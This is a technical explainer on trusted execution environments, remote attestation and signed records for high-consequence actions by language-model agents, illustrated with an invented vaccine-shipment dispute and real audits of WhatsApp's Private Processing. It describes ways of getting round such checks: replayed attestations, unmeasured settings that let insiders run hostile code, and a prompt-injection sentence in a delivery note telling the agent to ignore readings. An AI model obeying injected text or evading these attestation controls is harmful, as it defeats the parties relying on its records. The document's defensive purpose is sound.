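# Trusted execution environments and signed logs for high-consequence actions by machine agents

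## What a protected execution environment does for a machine agent

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. This isolation is meant to stop the machine's owner and operating system from reading or changing the code and memory inside the TEE. Phones use TEEs to check fingerprints and guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent out servers that have them under the name "confidential computing". *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the usual definition of that term, which is the protection of data in use. Data is in use while a program is working on it, as opposed to when it is stored on a disk or crossing a network.

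Engineers have also begun to put machine agents, or at least the parts that hold keys, inside TEEs. A machine agent is software, often built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions in outside systems without a person approving each step. Some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo, such as making a large payment or switching equipment in a substation. After such a high-consequence action, whoever bears the consequences will want to know which program acted, on what data, with which credentials and under which version of the rules. A governed execution context is a protected environment that fixes those things in advance and records what the agent does.

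### What an administrator can change on an ordinary server

An administrator with full privileges on an ordinary server can replace a program, edit its data, copy its passwords and keys, and then edit the log, and outsiders have little chance of noticing. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of the servers the company built for its AI features, points out that a user's device has no widely deployed way to confirm that a cloud service runs the software its operator says it runs, or to detect that the software has changed. The risk exists even when everyone acts in good faith, because staff need very broad access during an outage, and it is hard to limit that access while they are using it.

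A British case unrelated to AI shows what this can look like. The Post Office prosecuted branch managers, known as subpostmasters, based on shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, the branch accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal set out what an earlier judge had found. Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it. An internal note from 2010, about a bug then affecting some 40 branches, considered having Fujitsu write corrections directly into the branch accounts and listed "questions of 'tampering'" among the risks.

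Tampering with an agent built on a language model may require changing only a few lines of plain English. Developers give such a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, and Grok began raising South African race relations in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and conceded that it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on.

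In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts, which xAI blamed on a system prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that the line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, and he called the company's manual publishing process plainly inadequate. A published policy can differ from the one the running system has loaded.

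Adding more software to the same server doesn't close the gap. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes the usual defences, which include prompt filters, output classifiers and tool sandboxes. All of them run above the operating system and the hypervisor (the layer that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), so whoever controls those layers can silently bypass them. Computing on encrypted data removes the need to trust the machine, but by the survey's figures it multiplies the work by a hundred to ten thousand, which is too slow for a large model that has to answer while someone waits. These limits have led to interest in hardware-based protection.

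### A vaccine load and a clause in two versions

The example used from here on is invented. A truck collects a refrigerated load of vaccines worth €400,000 on 29 September. On 3 October a sensor in the truck records 42 minutes above 8 °C. A machine agent reads the file and proposes a decision on whether the carrier must pay under clause 7.2 of the transport contract. Under version 3 of the clause, the carrier must pay after more than 30 minutes above 8 °C. Version 4, which applies to loads collected on or after 1 October, raises that limit to 60 minutes.

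Forty-two minutes is between the two limits, so the carrier pays under version 3 and owes nothing under version 4. The agent also has to use the right date, since the truck collected the load before 1 October and the load warmed up after it. A lot of money therefore depends on a very short computation, and on an ordinary server an administrator who wanted a different answer could intervene at several points.

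| Item | In the vaccine case | What an administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The agent's program and its standing instructions | Add an instruction that favours the carrier |
| Inputs | The temperature readings and the collection date | Delete 12 minutes of readings, which leaves exactly 30 |
| Credentials | The key with which the agent submits its proposal | Copy the key and submit a different proposal |
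| Clause version | The text of clause 7.2, with the dates and cases to which it applies | Put version 4 in the place of version 3 |
| Signed record | A statement that ties the four items above to the proposal | Edit the log, or write a new one |

The code, inputs, credentials and clause version have to be fixed before the agent acts. The signed record comes at the end and is the only one of the five items that the carrier is likely to see.

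### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "30" to "60" in clause 7.2 gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a hash can identify one exact text. But it doesn't show who computed it, and an administrator who changes the clause can also replace the hash stored beside it.

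A digital signature also identifies who signed a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the file and the key. If someone alters the file afterwards, the check fails. This works only if the private key stays secret. An administrator who can read the key from the server's memory can sign a doctored record, and it will pass the same check as a true one.

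A TEE keeps the key, and the program that uses it, where the administrator is not supposed to be able to reach them. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the mechanism in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The memory chips hold the protected program's data only in encrypted form, so someone who copies the memory cannot read it. When the program reads some of that data, the hardware decrypts it with a key specific to that program. The program works on the plain data inside the isolated part of the processor, and the hardware encrypts the result before it leaves. A TEE that protects a single program, or part of one, is called an enclave, while a confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Neither can stop the operator from switching the machine off.

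Isolation alone would not help the carrier, who can't see from a distance what the TEE contains. So when the TEE starts, it hashes the code and configuration that the server has loaded into it. This hash, called the measurement, changes if even one line of the agent's program changes. In remote attestation, the processor can then produce a report that includes the measurement and sign it with a key that the hardware protects and the chip's maker vouches for. Someone elsewhere who knows the approved program's measurement compares it with the one in the report, and sends data or keys only if they match. The exchange of messages can introduce security problems of its own.

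Signatures do not expire by themselves, so a report that a genuine TEE signed last month will still pass the signature check today. ANSSI warns that an attacker could capture such a report and replay it from a machine with no TEE. An out-of-date clause with a valid signature poses the same problem, as does last week's temperature file. Extra mechanisms are needed to ensure freshness, which means that a message, memory value or file is the current one and not an old one replayed.

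The guarantee depends on a set of components that must all work correctly, which security engineers call the trusted computing base. For the vaccine agent, this includes the processor and its firmware, the chip maker's keys, and all the software inside the TEE. It is supposed to exclude the server's own operating system, hypervisor and administrator, but how far it does so is disputed. ANSSI judges that confidential computing is worth having because it makes attacks harder, but that it is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It also notes that cloud providers often load their own code into a customer's confidential virtual machine, where some of it may escape measurement. A TEE therefore reduces the number of parties one has to trust, but security still depends heavily on those that remain.

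### Putting the pieces around an agent

In the vaccine case, the measurement identifies the code. The measured program can hash the temperature file and clause 7.2, which shows which inputs and which version of the clause it used. A separate service can hold the agent's credentials and release them only to a TEE with the approved measurement. The program then signs the record with a key that never leaves the TEE.

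Many agents send their questions over the network to a language model that another company runs. The measurement then provides weaker assurance, because it covers the program that sends the questions but not the model that answers them.

Running the agent again cannot recover a missing record. The same model can give different outputs on the same inputs, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*, so a second run shows only what the agent might have done. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) formally propose what the record should contain. They describe a run as a triple *x* = (*C*, *T*, *R*), where *C* is the contract that governs the run, *T* is a stream of causally linked events, and *R* is the context needed to replay it. A run receives a certificate only if it passes a check on all three. They prove that any attacker with realistic computing power who gets a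 bad run past the check must have forged a signature, found two files with the same hash, or benefited from a failure in the deployment. I expect most trouble to come from the deployment, because the proof assumes an honest recorder, a complete list of events and a clock that never runs backwards, and somebody has to ensure those conditions hold on an actual truck.

Companies already use parts of this arrangement, most clearly for custody of keys. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase keeps the keys to its developers' wallets in enclaves on Amazon's cloud. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the program in the enclave checks rules on amount and destination before it signs a transaction. Coinbase's *Security* documentation says that even an administrator with full privileges cannot log in to the enclave. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* caps what an agent may spend per transaction and per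 session, and the keys never enter the language model's prompt. Another use is running models on private data. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes moving the company's most demanding requests, including those where a model uses tools, to protected machines in Google's data centres. Apple's engineers chose not to rely on the chips' isolation alone there, and they count everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base. However, Forough and colleagues found no broadly established framework that joins the parts from end to end.

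### Proof of what ran and proof of a right result

Suppose the carrier receives a valid record showing that the approved program read this temperature file, applied version 3 and proposed that the carrier pay. The carrier can now rule out a doctored program or a swapped clause, if the trusted computing base worked as intended. It can't yet conclude that it owes the money, because the sensor may have been faulty, version 3 may be the wrong version for this load, or the approved program may contain a mistake. Integrity of execution means that the stated code ran unaltered on the stated inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the outcome is correct.

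In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably attestation exposes tampering and how much a TEE slows an agent. Users of an online agent cannot tell whether its developer really runs the advertised guardrail, a program that screens what goes into and comes out of the agent. The researchers therefore ran the agent and guardrail together in a TEE and attached an attestation to each response. Besides the measurement, the attestation contained a hash of the user's question and the agent's response, which tied it to that exchange. The researchers then changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the attestation (100) and the response itself (100), and the check caught every change. The TEE made responses and screening roughly a third slower.

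Jin and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the guardrail, the content filter Llama Guard 3, on a set of real chatbot conversations. It caught 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was fine. Every one of those errors could have been accompanied by a valid proof. The researchers acknowledge this and ask developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

Horizon had both kinds of fault. If it had run inside a TEE, and someone independent had held the approved measurement, Fujitsu would have had two ways to insert transactions. It could have put a function for doing so in the measured program, where a reviewer could have found it, or run a different program, whose measurement would not have matched. But the earlier judge also found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had lasting effects on them. A TEE would have run the buggy code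 unchanged, and the Post Office could have gone to court with a validly signed record of a shortfall that did not exist.

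## Choosing the hardware and deciding whom it must keep out

In the Horizon case, the people who could alter a branch's accounts worked for the company that ran the system. A thief on the internet, or a subpostmaster who tampered with the terminal on the counter, would have required different defences. No platform on the market keeps everyone out, so a buyer has to start with a threat model, which sets out who might want to interfere with the action and what access they have.

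### Who might interfere

A survey by Forough and colleagues sorts an agent's adversaries into four classes. An external attacker controls no privileged software and can only send malicious inputs or watch what the agent does. A co-tenant rents space on the same physical machine. An infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor and the hardware configuration. A compromised agent feeds false information to the agents that work with it. The survey identifies the operator as the main adversary that confidential computing defends against.

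The scheme has no class for the agent's own developer. The survey assumes that the measured code is the code that the relying party (whoever decides what to do based on an attestation) means to trust. When €400,000 depends on that assumption, somebody should check it. The other party to the contract and whoever physically holds the device may also have a motive to cheat.

| Adversary | In the vaccine case | What a TEE stops | What it leaves open |
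|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A thief who wants to redirect the payment | Reading the agent's memory after breaking into the host's operating system | Misleading documents; bugs in the agent's own program |
| Cloud operator | An employee who controls the hypervisor | Reading or changing the agent's code, data and keys in memory | Switching the machine off; restoring old files; some physical attacks |
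| Person holding the device | The driver, with the temperature recorder in the cab | Reaching the signing key through the recorder's ordinary software | Moving the sensor; opening the case and attacking the chip |
| Developer | A programmer at the shipper's software supplier | Changing the approved program without changing its measurement | Bad code that the shipper approves |
| Counterparty | The shipper, as the carrier sees it, or the reverse | Swapping the program or editing a signed record unnoticed | False readings; a dispute over which clause version applies |
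| The agent itself | A language model that misreads the file | Reaching keys and rules held in a separate TEE | A wrong proposal within its permissions |

The developer's row is the weakest. Suppose the developer adds a line that lowers every reading by half a degree, and the shipper approves the release without noticing. The new program has a new measurement, the shipper puts it on the approved list, and every attestation from then on is valid. Forough and colleagues similarly note that a model poisoned during training will attest correctly and still give manipulated answers. The hardware only shows that the program has changed, so someone other than the developer still has to read the code and decide which measurements to approve.

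A TEE also doesn't protect an agent from misleading data. For example, a delivery note in the file might contain a sentence saying that the temperature alarm was a test and that the agent should ignore the readings. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ordinary software processes data according to fixed code, but a language model chooses its next step partly based on what it reads. The injected sentence can mislead the agent without breaking a password or changing any code, so the TEE runs that agent as it would any other.

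Forough and colleagues also set out nine security goals. Three are the secrecy of the inputs, of the model and its instructions, and of the agent's memory. Two more are execution integrity and tool-call integrity. Tool-call integrity means that nobody who controls the infrastructure can alter the agent's requests to outside systems. Message authenticity concerns who sent a message, and provenance concerns which sources and components influenced a result. The last two are freshness and resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing, patterns of memory access and similar signals.

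The vaccine case needs little secrecy, since both parties will see the temperature readings anyway. It depends much more on execution integrity, tool-call integrity, provenance and freshness. Of the seven research systems the survey scored, only two fully covered execution integrity, two tool-call integrity and two provenance, and none fully covered freshness.

### Where each platform draws its boundary

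*Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between enclaves and confidential virtual machines. An enclave keeps the trusted computing base small, but developers have to adapt the program and correctly identify which parts of its memory need protection. A confidential virtual machine runs existing software unchanged, but its trusted computing base includes a complete operating system.

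Intel SGX, which dates from 2015, is the main example of a TEE for a single program. Its enclaves leave the operating system out of the trusted computing base. In the first version, all the enclaves on a machine shared about 128 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a language model, which takes up gigabytes. Later versions relaxed the limit. Intel has also dropped SGX from its chips for personal computers and kept it only in its Xeon server processors. This rules SGX out for most edge devices, although Michaud and colleagues consider small, program-level TEEs essential for them.

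Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both protect whole virtual machines, and large cloud companies offer both. TDX relies on an Intel software module that runs in a special processor mode, while SEV-SNP relies on a separate security processor on the chip. *CCX* (2026) notes that this processor runs its own operating system. TDX also uses SGX enclaves internally to set up remote attestation, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), so a TDX customer still has to trust part of SGX.

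Arm's TrustZone is older than any of these and common in phones and embedded devices. It splits a device into a normal world and a single secure world, which usually belongs to the platform's vendor. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) notes that TrustZone does not encrypt memory or protect its integrity, and has no built-in remote attestation. These gaps are serious if the adversary has physical access to the device.

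Arm's newer design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), adds protected virtual machines called realms. In *Confidential Computing on Arm*, Mordaunt (2026) explains that the hardware keeps a table assigning each page of memory to one of four worlds, and checks it on every access, including accesses by attached devices. Only a piece of firmware called the monitor can change the table. Mordaunt describes the monitor as small, but *CCX* reports about 593,000 lines of source code in the trusted firmware it used. Some of that code may run outside the monitor.

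CCA was not yet available in production clouds in early 2026. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 processor includes it, and the company has since opened an early preview of virtual machines on that chip (Microsoft, 2026). Customers also need software that supports realms, and in July Mordaunt described the Linux support as unfinished.

With AWS Nitro Enclaves, the customer sets aside some processor cores and memory from a rented server, and Amazon's own hypervisor isolates them. The enclave has no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way for anyone to log in. But Amazon remains inside the trusted computing base. According to an AWS statement quoted by the security company Mithril Security, an enclave has the same protection from the cloud operator as an ordinary server of the same type. The enclave adds protection from the customer's own administrators and software.

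None of these CPU platforms can by itself protect a separate graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large language models. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU, but this mode needs TDX, SEV-SNP or a similar TEE on the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

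| Platform | Boundary | What the user must trust besides the chip and its maker | GPU protection | Edge use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program, or part of one | The enclave's code | None | Only with Xeon server chips |
| Intel TDX | Virtual machine | Its operating system; Intel's TDX module | With a confidential GPU | Server hardware only |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Its operating system; the security processor's firmware | With a confidential GPU | Server hardware only |
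| Arm TrustZone | One secure world per device | The secure operating system and everything in it | None for separate GPUs | Widespread |
| Arm CCA | Virtual machine (realm) | Its operating system; the realm manager; the monitor | Specified, with software unfinished | Promising, few products |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Virtual machine split off from a server | Its operating system; Amazon's hypervisor and staff | None | None, as it exists only in Amazon's cloud |
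| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | GPU | GPU firmware; the TEE on the CPU | Yes | Data centres only |

Forough and colleagues suggest matching each platform to a job rather than ranking them. For example, SGX suits small, sensitive components, while TDX or SEV-SNP suits whole agent services. All of the platforms are weaker against an attacker who can physically open the machine, and researchers have already broken several that way.

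### What stays outside the boundary

Even if the language model runs entirely inside a TEE, the safety of data held by outside services depends on those services. The temperature file comes from a storage service, clause 7.2 comes from a document database, and the payment order goes to a bank. Unless those systems have their own protection, an operator who cannot read the model's memory can still restore last week's copy of the database and let the agent work from that. Encrypting the connections hides what the messages say, but the operator can still see which tool the agent called, when, and how much data came back.

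Some designs save money by protecting only part of the model and running the rest on an ordinary GPU. One popular version reused secret values that had been computed in advance for speed. Forough and colleagues report an attack on this version that recovered the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

Agents in separate SEV-SNP virtual machines cannot share protected memory, because each machine is encrypted with its own key. They have to exchange encrypted messages, unless the designer puts many agents in one virtual machine, as the research system Omega does. Arm's realms are more flexible. The CAEC prototype lets them share memory once they have attested each other, which cut processor work by a factor of up to 209 compared with passing encrypted data through ordinary memory.

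### What the protection costs

In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, running a language model in a TEE slowed it by about 1% to more than 200%, depending on the hardware and how well it was set up. Chrapek and colleagues, who received hardware and other support from Intel, ran Meta's Llama 2 models on CPUs and GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a rented server in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used NVIDIA's newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market.

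| Benchmark | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel Xeon processor with SGX | Llama 2 | 5–6% |
| | One Intel Xeon processor with TDX | Llama 2 | 6–11% |
| | Two Intel Xeon processors with TDX | Llama 2 | 12–24% |
| | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% less throughput; 22% longer wait for the first word |
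| | One H100 with TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% less throughput; 28% longer wait |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s with TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% less throughput |
| | Eight B200s with TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% less throughput |
| | Eight B200s with TDX | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential result. The table uses the more common method of dividing by the unprotected result, which gives 15% and 17%. They also found that the larger model reached its maximum load earlier in confidential mode, and suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar machines.

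Asad and Grunseid traced much of the GPU slowdown to the small commands the CPU sends it. In confidential mode, each command crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. Producing one token (a word or piece of a word) can take well over a hundred commands. In their synthetic test, confidential mode lengthened one such step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one bundle, the step took 2.6 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.5 without it. On a single B200, widely used serving software lost 35–39% of its throughput as shipped, but under 1% after they patched and configured it. That could explain part of the gap between the two H100 studies, but this is a guess because Wang and colleagues did not profile their system.

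Large batches spread the fixed overhead across more requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on NVIDIA's H200. On CPUs, the serious slowdown starts when a model needs two processors, because the link between them encrypts all traffic and the drivers place data badly. SGX then became up to 230% slower. There is less evidence for small edge machines, although Forough and colleagues cite a 22% overhead for a model running on a device with Arm's CCA.

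The rental price can matter more than the slowdown. For small batches and short inputs, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX. The CPU lost that advantage at batches of about 128 requests. An agent that decides one claim per delivery runs much smaller batches. Its costs may come mainly from starting and attesting the virtual machine, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

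### How many organisations use it

The most widely quoted figure for adoption of confidential computing comes from a survey of 600 organisations by the market research firm IDC. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports that 75% were adopting the technology in July 2025, but only 18% had it in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include companies that sell the technology, paid for the study.

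The choice of respondents probably raised the figures as well. All of them helped to specify or develop systems that process confidential or regulated data every week. Half came from financial services, healthcare and government, where production use ran from 21% to 37%, compared with 8% in the other industries. Bues calls use at the edge "nascent", which matters for anyone planning to put a TEE in a truck. Only 21% of respondents worried about slower computing, while 84.5% named checking attestations as a challenge.

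### Cryptography and hardware security modules

Four alternatives avoid some of the trust that a TEE requires, but they provide different guarantees. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, is far too slow for a large model. Chrapek and colleagues note that even simple image recognition takes minutes. The encryption hides the data from the server but doesn't show that the server ran the right computation. For the vaccine claim, it would add an enormous amount of computation to provide secrecy that nobody needs, and it wouldn't prove that the agent applied version 3.

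In secure multiparty computation, several parties hold pieces of the data and compute a result together without any of them seeing the whole. Forough and colleagues put its overhead at between a hundred and ten thousand times, the same range as homomorphic encryption. The method would make sense if the shipper and the carrier each had figures to hide from the other. The simpler protocols assume that everyone follows the steps, and detecting cheating adds overhead.

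A zero-knowledge proof comes closest to what the carrier wants. It can show that a stated program, run on inputs with stated hashes, gave a stated result, without revealing the inputs or relying on a trusted chip. Whoever produces the proof does most of the work, which grows with the length of the computation. Counting the minutes above 8 °C and comparing them with a limit is a short enough computation to prove realistically, but proving a large language model's whole run takes far more work. Like an attestation, the proof would still be valid if the sensor were faulty.

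A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs on request. Banks have used these modules for decades. Adding one doesn't slow the model down, since the model runs elsewhere. A signature from the module proves that somebody with permission requested it, but normally doesn't show which program made the request. An administrator with access could therefore get a false record signed, which is why the module works best alongside a TEE.

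Bues asked about the three cryptographic methods too. Between 55% and 67% of respondents would not consider them, with homomorphic encryption the least popular.

### Hardware for the vaccine claim

Suppose the shipper runs the agent on a rented cloud server. The shipper's own staff and the carrier have money at stake, while the cloud company has little reason to care who pays. The agent and a small open-weight language model should run together in a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and no GPU. The measured program can then hash the model's weights, which would be impossible if another company ran the model. The benchmarks suggest that a small model on one processor loses at most about a tenth of its speed, and for occasional short requests this setup should cost less than a confidential GPU.

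TDX keeps out the host, but not a shipper's administrator who has a password for the virtual machine. The software image therefore has to leave out any means of logging in, and the carrier or an independent reviewer has to check that it does. SEV-SNP would serve almost as well. The main argument for TDX is that Chrapek and colleagues tested language models on it and found that Intel's built-in matrix hardware reduced the overhead.

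A Nitro enclave is a good second choice, since it shuts out the shipper's administrators by design. It would suit two parties who both accept Amazon as neutral, though they could not later move the enclave to another cloud.

The truck needs something much smaller, because the recorder only has to collect readings and sign them. An Arm chip with TrustZone can do this and is easy to buy. But TrustZone leaves memory unencrypted, and the driver works for the carrier and has the recorder within reach for days. The signing key should therefore be in a separate tamper-resistant chip. Even then, the driver could put the sensor in a box of ice, and the recorder would sign the cold readings.

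## Attesting the environment before trusting it

In the vaccine case, the carrier has to send its temperature file to an agent on a cloud server that the shipper rents. Before sending it, the carrier can use remote attestation to check that the server is running the approved program inside a genuine TEE. Attestation protects the carrier only if the carrier's software checks every part of the server's reply.

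### One attestation, step by step

The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The attester is the TEE that must show what it is running, and the verifier checks its evidence on behalf of the relying party. An endorser vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements the verifier should expect. One organisation can fill several roles. Here the carrier is the relying party and runs its own verifier, Intel endorses the chip, and an independent reviewer supplies the approved measurement.

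1. The verifier opens a connection and sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
2. The program inside the TEE creates a new pair of keys for this connection and passes the nonce and a hash of the public key to the hardware.
3. The hardware puts both into a report, along with the measurement, the version of its own firmware (the patch level) and whether debugging is switched on. It signs the report with a key that the program cannot read.
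4. The verifier checks the signature. It then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the chip maker's root key, of which it already has a copy, and checks that the maker has not revoked any of them.
5. The verifier compares the contents of the report with what it expects.
6. The relying party decides whether to send the temperature file.

The hardware signs *R* = (*m*, *v*, *H*(*pk*), *n*), where *m* is the measurement, *v* the patch level, *H*(*pk*) the hash of the connection's public key and *n* the nonce. The verifier accepts *R* only if *m* is on its approved list, *v* is at least the required minimum, *H*(*pk*) matches the hash of the key the connection uses, and *n* is the nonce it just sent. Checking the nonce rules out an old report, and checking the key hash rules out a relay, in which an attacker forwards a genuine report from a TEE while the carrier's data goes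 to an ordinary server.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes a deployed version of this exchange. Private Processing runs language models on WhatsApp messages, for example to summarise unread ones, and Meta designed it so that its own staff cannot read the messages. The user's phone is both verifier and relying party. The app includes AMD's root key, the minimum patch levels and the list of revoked certificates, so nobody can swap them on the way to the phone.

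Chip makers use different report formats. RFC 9711 defines a common one, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which is a signed list of labelled statements called claims. An EAT can include claims for the nonce and the debugging status, and it can contain other tokens, so one message can cover the TEE, the agent inside it and the agent's models. A common format makes a verifier easier to write, but somebody still has to decide which claims the verifier should require.

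The key hash can fail to match in ordinary data centres, where companies often place a load balancer or security filter in front of their servers. Many of these devices decrypt the incoming connection and open a new one, so the carrier would see the device's key instead of the TEE's. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American non-profit MITRE and two vendors, estimates that this affects most real deployments. It recommends load balancers that pass the connection through without decrypting it. The alternative is a second encrypted channel inside the first, which only the TEE can open.

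Some cloud companies will verify the attestation and return a signed verdict. This is convenient, but it requires the customer to trust the cloud company again. The carrier and the shipper could reasonably accept that, since they regard the cloud company as neutral. A customer who bought a TEE to avoid trusting the cloud company should check the chip maker's signature directly.

### Where the expected measurement comes from

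Whoever approves a measurement has to connect it to source code that a person has read.

The most convincing way to show which code a measurement represents is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The carrier's reviewer can read the agent's code, build it, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the report, without having to trust the developer's machines or staff. But many ordinary build processes insert dates, file paths or ready-made components that outsiders cannot obtain, and removing these takes work.

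With a signed release, the developer signs the finished program or its measurement. The signature identifies who released the program, but a dishonest developer can just as easily sign a doctored one.

A transparency log makes it harder for a developer to secretly give one customer a special version of a program. The developer has to enter the hash of every release in an append-only log, and verifiers reject any program whose hash is missing. The log does not stop a bad release. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the log for Meta. Meta makes the logged programs available to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts private, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but not how it changed.

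An old program with a known flaw stays in the log forever, so a verifier also needs a way to reject it. Meta's log entries expire after weeks for the base system and after months for models. Meta also publishes a list of revoked programs every three hours.

The vaccine agent can use a simpler arrangement. Its program is small and both parties may read it, so a reproducible build is realistic. Because there are only two parties, they could list the approved measurements in an annex to the transport contract that neither could change alone.

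### What two audits of WhatsApp's system found

Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine Private Processing before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trail of Bits audit. Six consultants spent February 2025 reviewing the design, infrastructure and code, and treated Meta's own engineers as possible attackers. They found 28 issues and rated eight high-severity. In April 2026, Trail of Bits drew general lessons from the audit in a post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Four of the high-severity faults would have let a compromised system pass attestation.

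After it was measured, the TEE loaded some settings from a disk that the host supplied and the measurement did not cover. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start, and some values could make the system load extra code. An insider could have used this to run hostile code inside the TEE and log every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and restricts their length and characters. Trail of Bits concludes that developers should either measure whatever a TEE loads or treat it as hostile. For the vaccine agent, that includes small settings files that people may not think of as code.

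**Unmeasured hardware tables.** When a virtual machine starts, the hypervisor gives its operating system tables that describe the available devices and can contain small programs, which the operating system runs. The measurement left these tables out, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to the TEE's memory and used it to extract messages or keys. Meta's new bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, compares the tables with an expected hash, which the measurement now includes. Anyone who builds a confidential virtual machine should list everything the hypervisor supplies at start-up, then measure, check or refuse each item.

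AMD fixes security flaws by releasing new firmware, so the phone rejected TEEs whose firmware was too old. But it read the version from a field that the firmware itself filled in, so compromised old firmware could have entered any number it needed to pass. AMD's certificates are better evidence because each AMD chip has a separate signing key for each patch level, and the certificate for the key states that level. Firmware at an old level cannot normally obtain the key for a newer one. A verifier should always take a component's version from something the component cannot forge, so the phone now compares the certificate with the report before applying the minimum patch level.

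Earlier attestation reports did not include a nonce, a fresh random value, from the phone. Extracting the connection key from a TEE is difficult, but an attacker who did it once could have kept the key and its report and used both on an ordinary server from then on. Every phone that connected would have accepted the server as a genuine TEE. Each report now includes a random value that the phone sends when it opens the connection. The relying party should contribute fresh randomness to every attestation, and Trail of Bits recommends also signing a value derived from the whole opening exchange.

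Other checks existed but did not work. When Hess and colleagues altered a file so that it no longer matched its hash in the transparency log, the checking service printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. The TEE switched its GPU into confidential mode without verifying the GPU's own attestation, so a fake device could have taken its place. Phones also accepted log entries from test logs that nobody monitored. Meta fixed all three faults.

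NCC Group spent 115 person-days on a separate review in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings and highlights three. The hypervisor could attach extra network interfaces to the TEE, which could have leaked private data. An attacker could keep using an old image with known flaws indefinitely. Meta supplied the keys for the relay that hides users' identities, so it could have recognised particular users by giving them distinctive keys. Meta fixed these three and 13 others. It accepted the risk of four findings and left one unfixed pending planned development, and the reviewers rated none of those five above low.

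Both teams found that old images never expired. Bakos Lang and colleagues put this among their three most notable findings, while Hess and colleagues gave it their lowest rating, informational. A buyer who reads only the high-severity findings of one audit could easily miss an important problem.

### What Meta left unrepaired

By the end of the Trail of Bits review, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. All eight unfixed issues were of low or informational severity, but two of the partly fixed ones were of high severity.

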